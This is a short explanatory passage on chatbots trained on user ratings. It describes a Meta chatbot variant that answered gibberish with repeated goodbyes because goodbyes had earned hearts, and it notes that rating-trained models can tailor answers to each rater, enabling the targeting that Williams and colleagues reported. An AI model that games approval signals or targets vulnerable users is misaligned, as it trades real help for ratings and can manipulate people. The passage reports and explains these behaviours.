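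When users typed gibberish, the version of Meta's chatbot with the most weight on hearts sometimes answered each message with another goodbye. It was repeating something that had earned hearts in a different context. People rarely write conversations in which someone keeps saying goodbye, so a developer filtering human posts would be unlikely to find many.

A chatbot can also adapt its answer to the person who will rate it. A model trained on users' ratings learns from the conversation before each rating, so it can learn to answer a lonely user and a sceptical user differently. Popular tweets have to appeal to many readers, and a model trained on them gets no information about who liked them. Adapting to each user can make a chatbot more helpful, but it also allows the kind of targeting that Williams and colleagues found.
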